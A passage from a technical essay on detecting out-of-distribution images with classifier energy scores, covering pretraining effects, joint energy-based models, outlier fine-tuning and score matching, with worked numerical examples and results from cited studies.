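Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points, while the energy score's FPR95 fell by about 30 points or more in three of the four classifiers. The extra features evidently mattered much more for detection than for classification. The energy score's FPR95 hardly improved for the small DeiT3, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a better detector. The models are public releases whose training may also have differed in other ways.

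A model's pretraining data may include the "unfamiliar" classes. Li and colleagues noticed this when they compared 54 models. The largest-softmax detector improved fairly steadily with accuracy up to about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy, but ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on its classes.

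Overlap probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. SSB-hard also takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so if overlap were the main cause, the improvement should be largest there. For ConvNeXtV2-B, the energy score's FPR95 fell from about 84% to 48% on SSB-hard, but it fell further on the three far sets, from an average of 65% to 19%. This isn't conclusive, because ImageNet-21K covers so many plants, animals and objects that the far sets probably overlap with it too.

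Self-supervised training might help for a different reason, since it uses no labels to determine which distinctions the network can ignore. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, provide some indirect evidence. They accepted a classifier's prediction only if the image had enough close neighbours in the ImageNet training set, as measured by a second network. They scored each network used to measure closeness by how much this filtering raised accuracy, with 0 for no improvement and 1 for the best possible.

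For a transformer classifier tested on new ImageNet-style photographs, the score was 0.45 with DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images. It was 0.41 with an older self-supervised network trained only on ImageNet, and 0.19 with MobileNetV2, a small network trained on ImageNet's labels. The older network therefore achieved most of DINOv2's advantage over MobileNetV2 without any additional images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because MobileNetV2 is a weaker network and its 1,000-number output suggests that it supplied logits rather than features. The experiment also measures whether filtering removes errors, not whether it removes unfamiliar images.

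Li and colleagues accept that pretraining helps but argue that it doesn't help enough. They tested 12 models, the largest of which was a version of DINOv2. Even with this model's features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below perfect, and for every model the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle. The FPR95 of the four logit-based scores fell from 77–82% with a ResNet-50 to 45–56% with the large DINOv2 model. That is a substantial improvement, but detectors that miss about half of the unfamiliar images are still unreliable.

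### How much partial information is worth

These detectors, including the energy score, do much better than chance on most benchmarks, so their scores must contain information about an input's source. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 66.5% for the largest softmax probability, which means that it caught about a third of the unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Guessing would have caught 5% of the unfamiliar images. A score can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful, so the evidence doesn't support dismissing the whole approach.

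Detection on the Textures set was better than chance overall but close to chance on its striped images. This suggests that good average performance is a poor guide to how well a detector handles any particular kind of unfamiliar input.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method, whether or not it uses a classifier, can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. A detector built on a classifier in effect assumes that unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones in the features the classifier happened to learn. Broad pretraining makes this assumption more plausible, but an engineer can check it only for the kinds of input that someone thought to collect, not for kinds that nobody anticipated.

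## Training a classifier so that its logits track the data density

Broad pretraining gives a network better features, but it doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't constrain the common offset. Adding a loss term that depends on the offset can make the implicit density resemble the data. The most direct choice is the likelihood of the images themselves. Grathwohl and colleagues trained classifiers this way in the paper that proposed the implicit density, and called the result a joint energy-based model (JEM).

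### The likelihood gradient

The log probability of a labelled image splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)$$

Maximising the first part is ordinary cross-entropy training. The second part is the energy score minus $\log Z$. Writing $s(x)$ for the energy score and $\theta$ for the network's weights, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(x)=\nabla_\theta s(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta s(x')\right]$$

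where $x'$ is an image drawn at random from the implicit density. The first term raises the score of a training image. The second term comes from $\log Z$ and lowers the score of images that have a high density under the current model.

Suppose the data contained only three images, in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. If all three start with the same score, the model gives each a probability of one third. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to the scores is 0.27 for the first image, −0.03 for the second and −0.23 for the third, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the data's. An offset that differs between images changes these probabilities, so the likelihood determines the offset up to a constant, whereas cross-entropy does not depend on it.

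### Langevin sampling and the replay buffer

The second term needs samples from the implicit density, and nobody can list all possible images to draw them exactly. JEM approximates them with Langevin sampling, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly applies the update

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\nabla_x s(x)+\sigma\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise in every pixel, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The gradient $\nabla_x s(x)$ equals the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, because $Z$ is the same for every image and drops out. The gradient term moves the image towards higher density, and the noise keeps the samples from all collecting at the peaks.

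In theory, the samples converge to the implicit density if $\sigma^2=2\alpha$ and the steps gradually shrink. Grathwohl and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$. Meeting the condition with $\alpha=1$ would have required $\sigma\approx1.4$, enough noise to obscure pixel values that run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler. If the steps were small, sampling with this ratio of gradient to noise would converge to the implicit density raised to the power $2\alpha/\sigma^2$, or 20,000, which is concentrated almost entirely at its highest peaks. With only 20 steps per update, the sampler probably doesn't reach that distribution either. So the term that should represent $\log Z$ lowers the score wherever this short procedure ends.

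Twenty steps are also too few to turn noise into anything like a photograph. JEM therefore keeps a replay buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, and starts from one of them 95% of the time and from noise otherwise. Without the buffer, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update, and each step takes about as much computation as an update of an ordinary classifier. With the buffer, training took about 36 hours on one GPU.

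The buffer made the content of samples depend on their age, which would not happen in a fair sample from any fixed density. On CIFAR-10, samples that had spent little time in the buffer almost always looked like frogs, and those that had been there a long time almost always looked like cars.

Training was also unstable. Occasionally a sample from the buffer had a far lower density than the others, and its gradient, orders of magnitude larger than usual, made the model diverge. Neither clipping the gradients nor ignoring unusual samples solved the problem without harming the model. Grathwohl and colleagues restarted failed runs from a saved checkpoint, lowered the learning rate, or increased the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40.

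### A density trained on the data detects worse

JEM was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a plain network. Most of this difference probably arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, which on its own raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. JEM, which also adds the likelihood term, had an error of 7.1%. On CIFAR-100, JEM was two percentage points less accurate than a plain network of the same design, but its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely.

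*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* compares JEM's detection AUROC with that of the energy score from a plain classifier. All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | JEM, log density | JEM, largest softmax | Plain classifier, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
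| CelebA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The first and last columns both use the log-sum-exp of the logits as the score. Only JEM's training pushed this score towards the log density of the images, yet the plain classifier's score detects unfamiliar images better on all three sets, and by a wide margin on house numbers.

This comparison is confounded because the networks differed in design, JEM was less accurate, and its sampler was only approximate. The first and middle columns, however, come from the same JEM networks, and there the class probabilities separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs better than the trained density did. Differences in design or accuracy can't explain that gap.

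The likelihood term did make the density low for noise. In detecting images of uniform random noise, JEM's log density had an AUROC of 1.00, while its largest softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.41. But the density was not much lower for out-of-distribution photographs than for in-distribution ones.

Either JEM failed to learn the density of the data, or that density is a poor test for unfamiliar photographs. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Among the images JEM generated, the hundred it assigned the highest density all showed cars, and within each class it assigned the highest densities to objects on white backgrounds. This evidence isn't conclusive, because car images could really be more concentrated than images of other classes, even though all ten classes are equally common.

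*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, 2026) replicated JEM by training it twice on CIFAR-10 with the published settings and 40 sampling steps, changing only the random seed between runs. Accuracy was 92.9% and 92.5%. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.57 and 0.61 at the last usable checkpoints, below the published 0.67. Across five sets of unfamiliar images, both runs averaged an AUROC of about 0.70.

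Knopov also measured the AUROC on SVHN at seven checkpoints in each run. It was below 0.5 at half of the fourteen checkpoints, meaning house numbers tended to get a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. In one run it went from 0.42 to 0.57 and back to 0.50 within thirty passes through the data, while accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The true density of CIFAR-10 images ranks the two sets in only one order, so whichever order is correct, half of the checkpoints must have had it wrong. Once accuracy had passed 92%, it was of little use for identifying those checkpoints.

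At the best checkpoint of that run, the average energy scores were very close, at 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 0.21 for SVHN. Small changes in the network could easily reverse their order.

Both runs diverged, after 116 and 122 passes through the data, and so did two further runs with a modified sampler. In the two runs that recorded the divergence, the average score of the model's own samples fell from about 0.3 to below −37 within one pass, while accuracy on the training images was still above 99%. Each of the standard runs took more than a day on one data-centre GPU.

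### Energy-based models in general

JEM is one of several ways to train a network's output as an unnormalised density. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) compares three training methods. The first uses Langevin sampling, as JEM does. The second, VERA, trains another network to supply the samples. The third, sliced score matching, fits the gradient of the log-density and needs no samples from the model. The paper also compares these methods with a normalising flow, a generative model whose density is easy to compute exactly, and with the energy score of a plain classifier.

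They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally numerous, guessing gives 0.5 and the worst possible value is about 0.31. Averaged over all their tests, the three methods beat the plain classifier's energy score by 36% to 63%. The methods ranged from 12% better to 4% worse than the normalising flow.

Much of the large gain over the plain classifier comes from inputs other than photographs, so it conflicts less with the JEM results than it seems to. On two sets of numerical measurements with some classes held out, the plain classifier's energy score got 0.33, close to the worst possible value, while the flow got 0.99 and 0.94 and the Langevin-trained model got 0.98 and 0.73. In another test, Elflein and colleagues left the unfamiliar images unscaled, so their pixel values were far outside the normal range. The CIFAR-10 classifier's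 energy score fell to 0.307 in every run, which means it rated essentially every unscaled image as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image. A ReLU network should behave this way if its logits grow steadily with distance, which Hein and colleagues showed can happen.

Adding a cross-entropy term to train on labels had mixed effects. It improved detection of natural unfamiliar inputs by 30% on average, but on CIFAR-10 it helped only one of the three methods, and it made noise and constant images 12% harder to detect on average. As Elflein and colleagues gave cross-entropy more weight, the density began to grow exponentially with distance from the data. The two parts of JEM's loss can therefore conflict, because the likelihood requires a density that falls with distance from the data, while cross-entropy favors logits that keep growing.

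Elflein and colleagues' most successful change was to fit the energy-based models to a trained classifier's stored features instead of to pixels. This improved detection of unfamiliar natural images by 54% on average, and of unfamiliar artificial ones by 11%. They conclude that energy-based models trained on raw images have trouble learning features that reflect what the images show. Passing the features through narrow layers also helped, presumably because it forced the network to drop irrelevant detail.

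### Later joint models

Much of the later work on JEM aims at stability, image quality and resistance to attack rather than detection. *JEM++* gives the sampler a more informative starting point than uniform noise, which made training faster and more stable and allowed batch normalisation and a larger learning rate. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and evaluated JEMs almost exclusively on images. Elflein and colleagues' study is an exception, and its measurements suggest that trained densities may work better on tabular data than on photographs.

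Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, replaced Langevin sampling with an attack procedure. It makes contrast images by taking bounded steps up the gradient without added noise, and the network is trained to tell these images from real ones. On CIFAR-10, the method's FID, a distance between generated and real images, is about 9, compared with 38 for JEM. The work appeared at a conference the next year as *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*.

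Better images don't imply a better density estimate, though. Yin, Li and Rohde analysed an earlier version of the approach in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* and found that it learns the support of the data, the region where the density is above zero. They proved that the ideal output is ½ everywhere in that region and at most ½ outside it. Such a function could make a good detector, but it would give a common image and a rare one the same value. A network trained this way could therefore match the second premise less well than JEM but detect distribution shift better.

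*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Langevin sampling and adds images altered by an attacker. During training, the method searches for altered images with high energy, then reduces the energy gap between each one and its original. The average gap was 10.2 for a standard classifier, 5.9 for JEM and 0.9 for the new model. Under a strong set of attacks, the new model correctly labelled 69% of CIFAR-10 images and 32% of images from a subset of ImageNet.

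Closing the gap helps an alarm when the classifier labels the altered image correctly. But about a third of the attacked CIFAR-10 images still got a wrong label, and these would probably be hard to detect with an energy threshold, because the training was designed to make the energies of altered and original images similar.

*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) reports strong detection from a model that combines an energy-based model with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. AUROC was consistently above 0.96 in runs where the energies in the replay buffer became strongly negative. But these are the best values found while monitoring detection throughout training, and an engineer would need examples of unfamiliar images to choose a checkpoint that way. The checkpoints that detected best were not systematically those that generated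 the best images. If both abilities came from an accurate density, they should improve together more often.

### A density over features

Elflein and colleagues' success with stored features suggests modelling the density in feature space from the start, which *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* does without any sampling. Its detector, INK (for "intrinsic likelihood"), uses the log-sum-exp score from the von Mises–Fisher model described earlier, in which the features lie on a sphere and each class clusters around its own direction, all with the same concentration $\kappa$. If that model holds and the classes are equally common, the score ranks features by density.

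Rescaling features onto the sphere avoids one problem with the implicit density over inputs. The sphere's surface is finite, so the density always has a finite integral, and lengthening a feature vector before rescaling does not change its density. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and $\kappa=20$. A feature vector that points along one class direction, at right angles to all the others, has a density about 485,000 times higher than one at right angles to every class direction.

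The paper reports better detection than ASH on the OpenOOD benchmark, for both near and far unfamiliar images, and reports that the method also works with a vision transformer. Part of the improvement may come from discarding feature length rather than from the density model. Müller and Hein found that rescaling features to length one also helped the Mahalanobis detector, which assumes a different feature distribution.

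INK still trains with cross-entropy loss, which doesn't enforce its assumption. The loss leaves the common offset free, now as a function of features instead of pixels, and only the assumption determines it. INK also chooses the value of $1/\kappa$ used for detection, 0.05, by validation. That is sensible for a detector, but it doesn't establish that $\kappa=20$ describes how tightly the features cluster.

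A more direct remedy is to fit a density to the features after training the classifier. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) trains an energy-based correction on an existing classifier's features for in-distribution data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it matched or beat strong distance-based detectors. Such a model can learn the shape of the clusters instead of assuming it. Like INK, though, it can't separate two images that the classifier maps to the same features, and the logits no longer define the density.

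### Fine-tuning with outlier images

The methods so far learn only from familiar data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* also proposed showing the classifier examples of unfamiliar images, called outliers, and training the energies of the two groups apart. The approach adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

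The first penalty applies only to familiar images whose energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second only to outliers whose energy is below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$.

With margins of −23 and −5, for example, familiar images should have an energy score of at least 23 and outliers at most 5. The CIFAR-10 image with a score of 11.19 would incur a penalty of 11.81², or 139. The house number with a score of 7.11, if it were one of the outliers, would incur 2.11², or 4.5. (The paper lists candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round. With −5 as the familiar margin and −23 as the outlier margin, an energy of −10 would satisfy both, and the penalties would create no gap.)

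The penalties depend on the energy, so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes the penalties. In principle, the network can therefore satisfy them without changing any class probability.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images, excluding every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning took ten passes through the familiar data, and each step used twice as many outliers as familiar images. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 over the six test sets from 33.0% to 3.3% and hardly changed the classification error. The improvement was large on every set, including textures (52.8% to 5.3%) and house numbers (35.6% to 1.0%).

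Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier towards uniform softmax probabilities on the same outliers, reached 8.5%. When the familiar data were CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning lowered FPR95 from 73.6% to 47.6%, so the detector still missed almost half of the unfamiliar images.

### What the fine-tuned energy measures

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which quantity this training estimates. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar images and $q(x)$ the density of the training outliers, with both groups given equal weight. The probability that an image is familiar is then

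$$r(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

At any one image, the average penalty is $r\,(E-m_{\text{in}})^2+(1-r)(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$, as long as the energy lies between the margins. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best energy:

$$E(x)=r(x)\,m_{\text{in}}+(1-r(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal network has both this energy and the correct posterior. The energy score is therefore a rescaled version of $r(x)$, and it ranks images by the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. With margins of −23 and −5, an image three times as common among familiar images as among outliers gets a score of 18.5. The score would be the same if both densities were a million times lower.

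The result ranks inputs by density only if $q$ is constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a constant $q$ corresponds to using uniform noise as the outliers, so ranking images by their true density is equivalent to distinguishing them from uniform noise. They argue that this is poor preparation for recognising other kinds of photograph. JEM's results show the same pattern, since it detects noise perfectly but house numbers and other objects only weakly.

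By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends only on this ratio and on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the training outliers came from the same source as the unfamiliar inputs in use, no ranking would do better than one based on the ratio. But an engineer has to choose the outliers before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

The two bell curves from earlier, centred at −2 and +2, show what can go wrong. Suppose that the outliers are spread evenly between −10 and 10, or alternatively that they all come from a bell curve centred at +6 with variance 1. With the same margins as before, the ideal energy scores are:

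| Input $x$ | Familiar density | Score, evenly spread outliers | Score, outliers near +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.00007 | 5.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the outliers are evenly spread, the score is low on both sides. If they occur only near +6, the input −6 gets the highest possible score, slightly above the centre of a familiar class, because outliers are even rarer there than familiar inputs. A classifier fine-tuned on those outliers would do very well in tests on inputs near +6 but would confidently mistake −6 for a familiar input.

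### How much depends on the outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with outliers from OpenImages, a varied collection of photographs. These are the FPR95 values:

| Unfamiliar images | Plain classifier, largest softmax | Energy fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, new images | 63.7% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| CelebA | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| SVHN | 47.9% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
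| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 65.6% | 54.1% |

Energy fine-tuning almost solved the problem of detecting faces and new images from the outlier collection. It was worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images than the largest softmax probability of a classifier trained without outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the false positive rate rose from 80.6% to 92.8%, close to the 95% expected from guessing, and classification accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.5%.

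The two sets on which energy fine-tuning failed were collected and shrunk in the same way as CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. OpenImages was produced differently, but it also contains many animals and vehicles, so it is suspicious that a network could separate it from CIFAR-10 so completely. The network probably learned to recognise how the pictures were made as well as what they show, and that cue would be useless on images made in the same way as CIFAR-10.

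This also affects how to interpret the 2020 results, where fine-tuning with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images raised the energy score's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.87 to 0.94. The test images were not among those outliers but came from the same collection, so this was closer to a test on known outliers than on an unforeseen kind of input. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it, after other researchers reported offensive images in it.

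The choice of loss seems to matter less than the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with several alternatives, averaging each method's FPR95 over five combinations of familiar data and outliers. All but one averaged 18% to 20%. The exception, which used only the class probabilities of a jointly trained network, averaged 35%, and the plain classifier averaged 61%.

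Combining the ratio with the classifier's confidence made detection less dependent on the outliers. One of the alternatives assigns the outliers to an extra "background" class. The probability that an image is not background estimates $r(x)$ alone, and using it as the score gave an FPR95 of 72% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Using the largest probability among the ten ordinary classes multiplies $r(x)$ by the classifier's confidence, and this lowered the rate to 55%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this combined score when the unfamiliar inputs are not known in advance. The improvement comes from the posterior, the part of the logits that carries no information about density on its own.

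## Score matching and the gradients of the implicit density

Score matching requires neither the examples of unfamiliar images that energy fine-tuning needs nor the samples from the model's own density that JEM needs. It fits the gradient of the log density rather than its value, which removes the normalising constant from the problem.

### Why the gradient does not involve Z

The log-density gradient is the derivative of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the input. For an image it has one component per pixel value, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For the implicit density it is

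$$\nabla_x\log p(x)=\nabla_x\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}-\nabla_x\log Z=\sum_k p(k|x)\,\nabla_x f_k(x)$$

The constant $Z$ drops out, as in Langevin sampling, leaving the posterior-weighted average of the logit gradients. Computing this average takes one backward pass through the network.

Adding a common offset $g(x)$ to the logits adds $\nabla_x g(x)$ to the gradient of the implicit log-density. A loss that compares this gradient with the gradient of the data's log-density therefore depends on the offset, whereas cross-entropy does not. In the example with bell curves at −2 and +2, the logits $2x$ and $-2x$ give an implicit log-density with gradient $2\tanh(2x)$. At $x=10$ this gradient is 2, so the implicit density is still increasing away from the data. The gradient of the true log-density is $2\tanh(2x)-x$, which is −8 at the same point and points back towards the data.

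### Hyvärinen's objective

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed minimising the average squared distance between the two gradients:

$$J=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big\|\nabla_x\log p(x)-\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big\|^2$$

This looks impossible to compute, because nobody knows the gradient of the data density. Integration by parts removes it. With a single input variable, write $\psi(x)$ for the model's log-density gradient. Expanding the square gives $\frac12\mathbb{E}[\psi^2]$, a term that does not depend on the model, and the cross term

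$$-\int p_{\text{data}}\,(\log p_{\text{data}})'\,\psi\,dx=-\int p_{\text{data}}'\,\psi\,dx=\int p_{\text{data}}\,\psi'\,dx$$

The first step uses $(\log p)'=p'/p$, and the second is the integration by parts. The objective becomes

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\psi'(x)+\tfrac12\psi(x)^2\right]+\text{constant}$$

which requires only the model and an average over training examples. With many input variables, $\psi'$ becomes the sum of the second derivatives of the log density, one for each variable. This sum is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives.

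The derivation requires that the data density and the model's gradient both be differentiable, that both gradients have a finite mean square over the data, and that $p_{\text{data}}\,\psi$ go to zero at infinity so that the integration leaves no boundary term. Hyvärinen also proves that $J=0$ only when the model matches the data, if the model's density is positive everywhere and no two parameter settings give the same density.

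A one-dimensional Gaussian shows how the two terms work together. Suppose the data have mean 3 and variance 4, and the model's log density is $-m(x-\mu)^2/2$ plus a constant. Then $\psi=-m(x-\mu)$ and $\psi'=-m$, so apart from the constant,

$$J=-m+\frac{m^2}{2}\left(4+(3-\mu)^2\right)$$

The minimum is at $\mu=3$ and $m=1/4$, the correct mean and inverse variance. Minimising only the squared gradient would give $m=0$, a flat density, while minimising only the second derivative would give an infinitely narrow spike. Hyvärinen shows that the score matching estimate equals the maximum-likelihood estimate for Gaussians of any dimension.

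Score matching also finds the offset missing from the two-class example. If we add $-ax^2/2$ to both logits, where $a$ is adjustable, the model's gradient differs from the true one by $(1-a)x$. The mean of $x^2$ over the data is 5, so $J$ equals $2.5(1-a)^2$. It is zero only at $a=1$, the correct offset, whereas the cross-entropy loss is the same for every $a$.

Ordinary image classifiers may not meet the conditions for score matching. Pixel values are bounded, so the boundary term may not vanish if many photographs contain pure white or pure black. ReLU networks cause a worse problem. Within each linear region, every logit is linear, so its second derivatives are zero. The log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex, so the implicit log density can't curve downwards inside a region, as it must at a peak. Classifiers trained by score matching therefore need smooth units instead of ReLUs.

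### Avoiding the second derivatives

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the trace of the Hessian $H$ has 3,072 terms, and computing each one exactly takes roughly another pass through the network. Random projections require less computation. If $v$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of $v^\top Hv$ is the trace of $H$, so a few random vectors give an unbiased estimate. *Sliced Score Matching* (2019), the method behind one of the energy-based models that Elflein and colleagues tested, compares the gradients of the model's and the data's log densities along random directions, so it needs only the second derivative along each direction.

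Denoising score matching avoids second derivatives in the objective altogether. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a training image $x$ to make a noisy image $\tilde x$, and fits the model's gradient at $\tilde x$ to $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best possible fit is the average of these targets. An identity usually credited to Tweedie and Miyasawa equates that average with a log-density gradient:

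$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,\tilde x]-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of noisy images and $\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,\tilde x]$ is the best estimate of the clean image given the noisy one. For example, if clean inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the best estimate for a noisy value of 2 is 1. The formula then gives a gradient of −1. This matches the slope of the noisy inputs' log density at that point, which is −2/2 because noisy inputs have variance 2. A network that can remove noise can therefore be used to compute the log-density gradient of noisy data, though not of clean data.

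### Score matching applied to a classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret trained classifiers with Hyvärinen's objective in order to study explanations, not detection. A common way of explaining an image classifier's output is to compute the gradient of one logit with respect to the pixels and highlight the pixels where it is large. A common offset can change this gradient arbitrarily without affecting any prediction, so it is puzzling that the highlighted pixels often make sense to people. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they do so because the implicit density resembles the data density. Neither $Z$ nor the frequency of a class depends on the image, so the logit gradient is also the log-density gradient within the class:

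$$\nabla_x\log p(x|y)=\nabla_x f_y(x)$$

Their test was to push the implicit density towards the data or away from it, and see whether explanations improved or got worse. To make this affordable, they approximated the trace by the average change in the logit when small random noise $v$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, is added to the image:

$$\operatorname{trace}\approx\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[f_y(x+v)-f_y(x)\big]$$

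Because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, the slope cancels in the average and leaves the curvature. Each noise sample takes one extra forward pass, compared with two backward passes for a standard random projection. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the approximation more accurate but the estimate noisier.

The full objective was unstable. With a finite training set, it can fall without limit if the density has a spike at every training image. Adding noise to the inputs is a common remedy, but it didn't help here, so Srinivas and Fleuret added a small penalty on the square of the trace.

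They compared four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One was trained with cross-entropy alone, one added score matching, one added only the squared length of the logit gradient, and one, called anti-score-matching, pushed the trace up instead of down. To measure the quality of each density, they generated images by starting from random inputs and increasing a class's logit by gradient ascent. A separately trained classifier then labeled the images, and the GAN-test score is the percentage it assigned to the intended class.

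| Training | Accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Srinivas and Fleuret also measured how noise changes an image's implicit density within a class. Adding noise $\eta$ to an image $x$ multiplies its density within class $y$ by $e^{f_y(x+\eta)-f_y(x)}$. The classifier trained with cross-entropy alone gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Score matching and the gradient-norm penalty both reduced this error, and anti-score-matching made it worse.

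This result is direct evidence against the second premise, at least for this network. It concerns the logit of the labelled class, but it probably also holds for the energy score, which nearly equals that logit when the classifier is confident and correct, and can't fall below it when noise is added.

The GAN-test scores are weaker evidence that score matching improved the density. The gradient-norm penalty scored higher than score matching, even though on its own it favours a flat density. Srinivas and Fleuret call this result surprising. The test measures whether another classifier recognises the generated images, none of which looked realistic. A smoother network could score well on it without having a more accurate density.

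The results also depended heavily on the weights of the score-matching terms and the stabilising penalty. The best combination in a later search gave an accuracy of 75.37% and a GAN-test score of 85.64%, so the loss of six percentage points in the table is not inevitable. Another combination gave a GAN-test score of 40.72%, well below that of the ordinary classifier. With the heaviest score-matching term and the lightest stabilising penalty, accuracy fell to 9%.

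The results on explanations supported the hypothesis. Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy the classifier kept. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks were the best at finding unimportant pixels, and those from the anti-score-matched network were the worst. This held even when they used the gradients to explain the ordinary classifier. They did not test whether any of the four densities could detect OOD inputs.

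### Empty regions and separated clusters

Hyvärinen's objective averages over the data, so it penalizes errors in the gradient only where there are data. Detecting shift requires the density to be right in other places. The theorem that $J=0$ implies a perfect match doesn't help much, because real training makes $J$ small but not zero.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, show that a density can be very wrong even when $J$ is small. In one example, all the data come from a single bell curve, but the model includes a second one far away, where there are no data. Even when the model places 99.9% of its probability on the second curve, $J$ is only 0.0000016. A detector that used this density would rate inputs near the second curve as far more familiar than the training data.

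In another example, the data come equally from two distant bell curves, and the model has both curves but gives one of them a weight of 0.1%. $J$ is then 0.00000076. Close to one curve, the other contributes almost nothing to the density, so the weight acts as a constant factor, which has no effect on the gradient of the logarithm. The two weightings have clearly different gradients only in the gap between the curves, where there are almost no data. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had described the same limitation and suggested finding the clusters first, fitting a density to each, and weighting each by its number of examples. That requires a normalised density for every cluster, which a neural classifier does not provide.

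Labels don't solve the problem either. If cat and dog photographs form two clusters with nothing in between, we can add to every logit an offset that changes only in the gap, from 0 in the cat cluster to 5 in the dog cluster. Cross-entropy stays the same because the offset is common to all logits, and $J$ stays the same because the offset's gradient is zero wherever there are data. But the implicit density of every dog photograph becomes 148 times higher relative to that of the cat photographs, and an energy threshold might then flag ordinary cats while accepting very odd dogs. An offset confined to a region without training data, such as the one containing images of house numbers, would also leave both losses unchanged.

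Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that the problem may not matter for local uses of the gradient, such as denoising. Detection applies a single threshold to images that are far apart, so it is not a local use.

### How noise at several scales helps

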